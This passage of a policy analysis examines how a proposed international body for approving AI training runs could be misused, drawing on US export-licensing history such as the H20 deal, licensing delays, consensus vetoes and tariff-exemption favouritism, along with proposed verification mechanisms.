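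Cankaya and colleagues propose stronger protection against spying. Inspectors would receive only hashes, and the company could watch everything the device sent them. For the approval decision itself, Sastry and colleagues suggest zero-knowledge proofs, which show that a claim is true without revealing the information behind it. A company might prove that its run would stay below a limit without disclosing its code. It couldn't prove good intentions this way, because the claim must be precise enough to prove mathematically.

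### What exists today

Ansari reviewed 20 mechanisms for governing AI hardware. The ones most relevant to a workload review are at very different stages:

| Mechanism | Ansari's assessment |
|---|---|
| On-site inspection | Usable now |
| Distinguishing AI training from other jobs | Usable now if the data centre cooperates |
| Counting operations securely on the chip | Needs research and development |
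| Proving how a developer trained a model | Needs research and development |
| Starting a run only after several parties sign | Speculative |

Ansari writes that "no prototype exists" for joint approval. Software has identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, but nobody has systematically tested it against users who try to disguise their jobs. Nvidia's H100 already counts its own operations, but its counters are meant to help engineers find faults, and a determined user could interfere with them.

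Ansari cites an estimate that secure counting on chips would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread widely enough. Cankaya and colleagues have not built their gateway either, but they think a small team of engineers could build a demonstration version in a few months.

Governments could start sooner with inspectors, interviews and protection for whistleblowers. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively ready, but don't know how well they would work against a state determined to hide a violation. A treaty based on these methods would also need political support that Scher and colleagues say does not yet exist. Scher and colleagues propose starting with transparency and confidence-building measures, and describe the numbers in their draft as guesses that need further study.

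## What the licensing record predicts for AI workload approval

No institution yet approves AI workloads in the way these proposals describe, so the closest evidence of how officials would do it is their record on export licences. That record supports six predictions about what a reviewing body would be tempted to do. The known cases are too poor a sample to show how often it would give in to those temptations.

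### Trading approvals for concessions

In 2018 President Trump tied relief for the Chinese telecoms company ZTE to a trade deal, and in 2025 his commerce secretary said licences for Nvidia's H20 chip were part of a bargain over magnets. An approval is a convenient concession because it costs the government no money and needs no legislative vote, and officials can withdraw it later.

A body that approves AI workloads would have far more approvals to bargain with than an export licensing body does. Under the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, Chinese and American inspectors would both have to approve a mid-sized training run. A Chinese inspector could hold up an American company's medical model until the United States cut a tariff on Chinese cars, and the draft would not require him to give a reason.

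If officials traded approvals like this, the approvals would cluster around summits and trade deadlines, and several unrelated applicants from one country would receive them in the same week. The governments might also give different accounts of the deal. Chinese officials contradicted the American account of the H20 bargain and said that Washington had decided alone, according to Just Security's *Export Controls and U.S. Trade Policy*.

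Bargaining can also serve security. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Annual Report to Congress* says that in 2025 American negotiators used trade agreements to get several countries to align their export controls with those of the United States. A reviewing body could similarly demand better protection against theft at a country's data centres before it approved jobs there. Unlike a lower tariff on cars, that condition would reduce the risk of the jobs.

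One possible safeguard is to announce in advance what is not negotiable, as Just Security recommends for American controls. *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race*, from the think tank CSIS, argues that controls were historically "never treated as bargaining chips". The ZTE case alone shows that this claim is too strong for the recent past, but there does seem to have been a taboo, and part of it survived. In 2025 Trump bargained over the H20 but refused to let Nvidia sell China a version of its newest chips. An informal rule like this may stop governments from bargaining over the most dangerous AI workloads but do little to stop them from bargaining over slightly less dangerous ones.

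Written reasons would help more if they covered approvals too. Under Title 50 of the United States Code, officials should be open with applicants about why they refuse a licence, but an applicant who gets one has no reason to ask why. An official can therefore grant a licence as a favour without having to justify it to anyone outside the government.

### Nationality over content

The data-centre rule of November 2026 requires a Chinese hospital to get a licence for a large cancer-scan model, regardless of its purpose. Reviewers of AI workloads would probably rely on nationality too, since it is quicker to check than a workload's purpose. They would also be easier to blame for approving a workload that turned out badly if the applicant came from a rival country.

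The cleanest test would compare applications that use the same code, the same kind of data and the same amount of computing but come from different countries. If nationality dominated, these applications would get different decisions, conditions or waiting times.

Licensing offers only a hint of such a comparison. CSIS's *Delays and Uncertainty in the Export Licensing Process* reports a survey of 31 American technology exporters in early 2026. Firms that named China as a main market reported a median review of 210 days, against 135 days for the others. The second group had only seven firms, and sales to China may raise harder questions. But several firms said their China applications were waiting at the final stage for policy guidance from BIS's leaders. If they were right, those applications were delayed more because of the destination than because of the goods.

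A customer's nationality affects risk most when the finished model leaves the data centre, because a government could then make the customer hand it over. Nationality matters less if the model stays on monitored computers and the customer only sends it questions, so a reviewer who treated both cases alike would be using nationality as a substitute for assessing the risk.

Supervisors of exported supercomputers did judge individual programs, which is the obvious remedy, but in these cases officials had to decide about the country and the buyer first. India's weather centre turned away engineers who wanted to run missile calculations. Supervisors could judge programs there only because Washington had already decided, after a year of deadlock, to trust India with the machine. A research institute in Bangalore never received that approval.

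A body that approves AI workloads could hide the applicant's name from its technical reviewers, as some academic journals do with authors' names. This has no known precedent in export licensing, and it would be hard to do with inspectors who work inside the applicant's building.

### Vetoes over other quarrels

China has kept India out of the Nuclear Suppliers Group partly to protect Pakistan, and Russia is said to block Wassenaar Arrangement controls that would tighten sanctions on it. Under a consensus rule, a member with no stake in an AI workload loses nothing by blocking it and may gain something elsewhere.

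Suppose a body with 48 members, like the Nuclear Suppliers Group, approves each AI job by consensus, and each member independently objects to 2% of jobs for reasons unrelated to the job. The chance that nobody objects is 0.98⁴⁸, or about 0.38, so only about 38% of jobs pass, even though each member approves 98% of them.

| Members who must all agree | Jobs that pass |
|---|---|
| 2, as in the draft treaty's first council | 96% |
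| 16, as in CoCom in 1988 | 72% |
| 42, as in Wassenaar | 43% |
| 48, as in the Nuclear Suppliers Group | 38% |

For 90% of jobs to pass in the largest group, each member could object to only about one in 450.

The 2% objection rate is invented, and the result depends heavily on the assumption that members object independently. Allies tend to object to the same things. If all 48 members objected to the same jobs, 98% would pass. A real body would approve between 38% and 98%, depending on how much its members' objections overlapped. The Nuclear Suppliers Group and Wassenaar avoid this problem by leaving each licence to one government.

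If a member vetoes AI workloads for political reasons, its objections should increase when the dispute begins, target the opponent's applicants regardless of their workloads, and stop after a settlement. Japan's licensing of chemical exports to South Korea roughly followed this pattern.

China has used its controls in similar ways. According to Just Security, it restricted rare earth exports to Japan in 2010 in response to tensions between the two countries. In January 2026 it imposed new controls aimed at Japan, and CSIS reports that exports of the controlled products to Japan fell by 43% in the first two months. So neither government that would run the draft treaty has a record of keeping licensing separate from its disputes.

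Major governments may refuse to join a body that can overrule them, and an AI agreement without the United States or China would be worth little. A veto also protects everyone from a majority that is too relaxed about danger. These are strong reasons to give some members a veto, but they don't show that all 48 need one. Consensus is slow even without feuds between members. According to CSIS, Wassenaar takes three years on average to add or revise a control.

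Requiring more than one objection to stop a job would let many more jobs pass. In the illustration, about 93% would pass if three objections were needed. However, a single government with good secret intelligence about a dangerous job could no longer stop it alone.

CSIS favours smaller coalitions for export controls, and the allies who adopted matching chip controls outside Wassenaar moved faster. This approach suits export controls better than the approval of AI workloads. A few countries that make a scarce machine can withhold it from everyone else, but they can't make a non-member that already has chips submit its training runs to the coalition for approval.

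### Delay as refusal

During the 2025 backlog, American exporters waited months for licences that BIS had not refused. A reviewer who wants to stop an AI workload has a reason to delay the decision rather than refuse. In export licensing, BIS must give reasons for a refusal and the company can appeal it, but the company has no decision to appeal while its application is pending.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's annual report gives an average licence review time of 62 days for calendar 2025, the latest official figure. If the review of a 7-day training run took that long, the developer would wait almost nine times as long for approval as for the run itself.

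The gap widens if each run depends on the results of the last. Five such runs would take 345 days, including five weeks of computing. A competitor who needed no permission could complete 49 runs in that time.

This comparison is too harsh in some respects. A developer could apply while still preparing the data, and a body set up for AI might work faster than an office that also handles machine tools and aircraft parts. But the 62-day average covers only applications BIS has finished reviewing, so those still pending don't raise it. In CSIS's survey, 56% of firms reported average reviews of more than 180 days. Some applications had been pending for one to two years, according to a US-China Business Council survey (2026). Companies with a grievance are more likely to answer surveys like these, and CSIS acknowledges this about its own.

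Slow reviews often have mundane causes. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS had not made a long-term staffing plan since 2016 even though its workload had grown, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Needs Better Communication About Export Licenses With Other Agencies, GAO Says* (2025). CSIS also judged the problems to be mainly administrative.

BIS's own figures support this. They put the average for 2024 at 60 days, so most of the increase from 38 days in fiscal 2023 happened before Trump returned to office. This is evidence against blaming his appointees for the whole slowdown. The 2024 figure is hard to check, however, because Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the banking committee, was still asking for BIS's 2024 annual report in July 2026, in a letter published by the Senate Banking Committee (2026).

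Outsiders could tell whether an approval body is overloaded or is using delay as a refusal by looking at the order of its decisions. If it is overloaded, most applicants wait longer, but it decides cases roughly in the order they arrive. If it is using delay as a refusal, certain countries or companies wait at the last stage while the body decides later applications first. Even when overload is the only cause, well-connected applicants have an advantage. Several firms told CSIS that they had hired law firms with personal ties to BIS officials to find out where their applications stood.

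Deadlines have been a poor safeguard. The 90-day limit in the Bureau of Industry and Security's (BIS) *Procedures for processing license applications* did not prevent the backlog. Congress's stated aim in the United States Code is to finish most applications within 30 days. In a US-China Business Council survey, only 30% of responding companies thought BIS largely or moderately kept to its procedures and timelines, compared with 47% for other export-control agencies.

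House Foreign Affairs Committee Democrats' *Meeks, Issa Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Address Historic Backlog* describes a bill that would direct BIS to decide license applications within 90 days, a deadline already in the regulations. The bill also calls for an audit, which may do more good.

A deadline has more force if reviewers lose something by missing it, as the departments that advise BIS do but BIS itself does not. If the deadline passed, a workload body could let small jobs start provisionally under monitoring and stop them if reviewers found a problem, but it would be reckless to do this for the largest training runs.

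### Payments and pledges

The Trump administration took 15% of Nvidia's revenue from H20 sales in China, imposed a 25% tariff on the H200, and approved chip exports to the Gulf after large investment pledges. Permission that competitors lack is worth money, so whoever grants it can ask for a share. The same would be true of permission to train a model months before a rival.

Nobody has measured the effect of money on export licences, but there is good evidence from US tariff exemptions. From 2018, importers could ask the US Trade Representative to exempt products from new tariffs on Chinese goods. *The Political Economy of Tariff Exemption Grants* (Fotak, Lee and colleagues, 2025) covers 7,015 of these requests, of which officials granted 1,022 (14.6%).

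The study compared the outcomes with the companies' donations in the 2016 elections, two years before the tariffs. An increase of one standard deviation in donations to Republicans, who held the presidency, raised the chance of approval by 3.9 percentage points. The same increase in donations to Democrats lowered it by 3.4 points. These effects are large, given that only about one request in seven succeeded. Requests that met the official criteria were also more likely to be approved, so politics influenced the decisions but did not fully determine them.

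Giving money to the opposition reduced a company's chances, which is hard to explain if well-connected companies just write better applications or have better information. The pattern also held when Fotak and colleagues accounted for the company's state, its industry and the number of jobs at stake. The study's weakness here is that tariff officials were not judging security risks, and someone deciding about a dangerous export may feel more constrained.

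In a workload system, signs that approvals were being sold would be a fee that rose with the commercial value of a job instead of the cost of reviewing it, or approvals that went disproportionately to donors and investors. An investment followed by a favourable decision is much weaker evidence. Warren's letter says that BIS gave the Emirati company G42 access to advanced AI chips without a licence after Emirati officials and entities had invested hundreds of millions of dollars in Trump family cryptocurrency ventures. The letter does not establish that the access was given in return for the investments.

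Charging applicants can be reasonable because reviews cost money. Just Security suggests that Congress could allow a transparent and proportionate licence fee and spend the proceeds on faster decisions. The State Department already charges arms exporters to register. A published fee that was the same for every job of a given size would give officials nothing to bargain over.

ECRA bans all licensing fees, but the ban did not stop the H20 and H200 arrangements.

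Independent oversight has a better record, at least in one case. In the same year as the China tariffs, the Commerce Department ran a separate exemption scheme for steel and aluminium, overseen by an inspector general. Fotak and colleagues found no link between political donations and approvals there. The two schemes covered different goods and industries, so oversight may not explain the difference. Still, the same administration ran both, and donations mattered only in the scheme without effective oversight. In their summary for the Cato Institute, the researchers conclude that federal institutions "do not prevent" officials from rewarding supporters with tariff exemptions, but their steel result suggests that some institutions might.

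### Secrecy

The public didn't learn who had received H200 licences until almost a year after Trump opened the market, and it still hasn't seen what the departments recommended. Reviewers of AI jobs would handle training code and data, which are usually more sensitive than a chip order, so they would have stronger reasons to keep their files confidential.

Some secrecy would protect against spying by other members. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a scholarly study of CoCom and its successors, reports that Russia has used information shared through Wassenaar to gather intelligence. A developer with valuable code would have the same worry. But the confidentiality that protects the code would also protect an official who refused the developer's job as a favour to a competitor.

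This prediction is inherently hard to test. The signs would be late reports, totals without reasons, and leaks that contradicted the official explanation. Decisions not to act are the hardest to detect. Warren's letter cites press reports that BIS declined to add more than 100 companies to the Entity List although officials had flagged them as security risks. Readers of the list could not have known this, because it doesn't show the companies that officials decided to leave off.

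Openness doesn't prevent favouritism either. The tariff decisions were public, and investors seem to have understood how they were made. A company's shares rose by about 2% over five days when it got an exemption that had looked unlikely, but barely moved if its chances had looked good, partly because of its political connections. Fotak and colleagues conclude that officials can sell favours even when their decisions are public. But they could show this only because they had thousands of decisions to analyse, and outsiders have no similar data for export licences.

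The British government has published licensing statistics by country for every quarter since January 2008, in *Strategic export controls licensing data*. Such figures can show a sudden change in how one country is treated, but not the reason for it. A body that approves AI workloads could similarly publish approval rates and waiting times by country and size of job without exposing anyone's code.

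Export Compliance Daily's *Lawyer* (2025) reports that a trade lawyer expected reviews to take longer for licences covered by the 2025 law on reporting to Congress, because BIS would scrutinise those applications more closely. Disclosure to legislators, a safeguard against secrecy, can therefore worsen delay unless the reviewing body also gets more staff.

Courts are the other possible check. Evans (2026), in *Trade, Tariffs, Sanctions, and Security*, proposes a framework for deciding how far judges should defer to the government in national security cases. This would help a developer who was refused a license only if a judge could hear the case, but Congress has exempted most export licensing from ordinary judicial review. The founders of a body that approves AI workloads would therefore have to decide whether developers can sue before deciding how much judges should defer.

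### How AI jobs differ from shipments

Licences are an imperfect guide to AI jobs, and the differences don't all point the same way.

On balance, reviewing every job makes political use more likely but also easier to catch, because officials get more chances to apply pressure and their decisions produce more evidence. If a body decided thousands of similar jobs a year, an auditor could detect a bias against one country fairly soon. Repeated reviews also let governments retaliate, since a country that blocks a rival's job may need the rival's approval days later. In theory, the threat of retaliation could deter both from blocking jobs for political reasons. The United States and China answered each other's export controls within weeks in 2025 and then agreed truces, which suggests that retaliation would bring disruption first and restraint later.

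**Reviewers can stop a job midway.** Unlike a shipment, a monitored job can start before reviewers finish checking it, which weakens the case for long delays. But a pause can do more harm than a refusal. A developer seven weeks into an eight-week run has paid for most of the computing and has no finished model, so it will concede more to reviewers than it would have before the run began. A rule that reviewers may pause a run only for something they have measured during it would limit the harm.

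**A data centre has better evidence of how chips are used than a customs officer does.** A customs officer sees a box of chips and a declaration about their use. As Ansari points out, a data centre already records how many chips a customer uses, for how long and how they are connected, because it needs this information for billing. These records should reduce political use of the approval process by giving honest reviewers facts to cite and making false excuses easier to expose.

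The improvement is smaller than it sounds, because such records show the size of a job much better than its purpose. Ansari notes that power readings alone aren't enough to distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. Reviewers could still disagree about what a model was for, and political motives could influence that judgment.

**An applicant refused approval for an AI workload may have nowhere else to go.** Foreign alternatives have always limited the power of export licensing. When American agencies argued for too long about a supercomputer for Bangalore, India gave up and built its own. In CSIS's survey, 88% of firms said that foreign competitors made comparable products. Officials know that a pointless refusal will send the business abroad, and exporters remind them.

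Today's cloud customers have similar options. Ansari writes that a customer turned away by one provider can split the work among several others. A system that pooled all the large computers, or locked their chips until reviewers approved a job, would aim to close that route. If it succeeded, it would be much better at stopping dangerous jobs. It would also give more leverage to anyone withholding an approval, and a refusal would not lose a sale to a foreign competitor. Of the four differences, this one adds most to the danger of political use, and it results from the system working as intended.

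### The case for political discretion

This analysis assumes that political influence on approvals is a fault, which many people who know export controls well would dispute. In 1979 Representative Jonathan Bingham argued that export controls can signal disapproval and influence another government's behaviour as well as weaken an adversary (The Foreign Service Journal, 2025). After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, the United States and its allies restricted exports of designer handbags to put pressure on the Russian elite. Few people would call that an abuse, even though handbags pose no threat. Officials were open about what they were doing, and their reasons concerned the country receiving the goods.

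A workload body that could consider only technical danger would have to approve harmless commercial jobs for a government that was invading another country. Its reviewers would also be unelected, and voters who change their government may reasonably expect licensing to change with it. BIS says that the Biden administration granted more than 2,100 licences for companies on the Entity List, while the Trump administration granted 16 new ones in the last nine months of 2025. BIS published the comparison to make the Trump policy look better, and it compares a four-year term with nine months, but the change was large and both policies have defenders.

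Scholars disagree about how far such discretion has distorted the controls. *Hard Then, Harder Now* gives three reasons why CoCom's restrictions kept spreading beyond strictly military goods: the Soviet military was genuinely hard to separate from the civilian economy, Washington used the controls as a broader foreign-policy weapon, and American politicians competed to look tough. The Foreign Service Journal sees more continuity, arguing that the aim of keeping a military advantage has survived from 1949. Both accounts can be true, since a policy can keep its central purpose while politics widens its scope.

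*Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) takes a more favourable view of export licensing, treating it as a working example of veto power over technology. Officials can require permission in advance, audit companies and seek prison sentences for deliberate violations. The example shows that governments can run such a system on a large scale, but not whether they use it for the right reasons, because the powers are the same either way.

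Some critics accept the bargaining but want better terms. Researchers quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Researcher* (2025) thought the United States should be getting more from the Gulf states in return for its chips. Others think that bargaining reduces the leverage that export controls provide. CSIS argues that allies will hesitate to adopt a control that Washington may trade away a month later, and that other countries will design American products out of their supply chains.

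That objection would be even stronger for a workload treaty. Countries would be giving up some control over their own computing in return for everyone's safety, and would have little reason to keep doing so if they saw approvals being exchanged for trade favours.

Fixed rules are the usual alternative to discretion, but companies design around them. Nvidia built the H20 to score 32 points below an American limit. A developer under a training ceiling could stop just short of it and improve the model by other means. Gupta and Reddie (2026) add in *The LLM Mirage* that some dangerous systems never come near such a ceiling. Ukraine's military uses AI models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on computers roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Reviewers would need discretion to examine a small job that seemed dangerous, because a rule that only counted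 operations would require them to approve it.

Gupta and Reddie argue that American limits on computing were easy to reverse because the government had never defined the harm it was trying to prevent. When the Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule and later allowed H200 sales to China, it did not have to show that any particular danger had shrunk, and the debate was about competitiveness and industry. Gupta and Reddie propose defining the weaponization of AI by what a system can do or what someone intends to do with it, and testing systems against that definition with regularly updated benchmarks, rather than giving officials more discretion.

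A definition like that would give political leaders a proper role. They could decide openly which harms to prevent and which governments to refuse, and reviewers would then apply those decisions to individual jobs. Politics could still shape the rules themselves, as when Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule for everyone as part of a trade truce. But exporters, allies and Congress all knew about that suspension and could object to it, whereas a developer who gets no answer on a single application may never learn that there was anything to object to.
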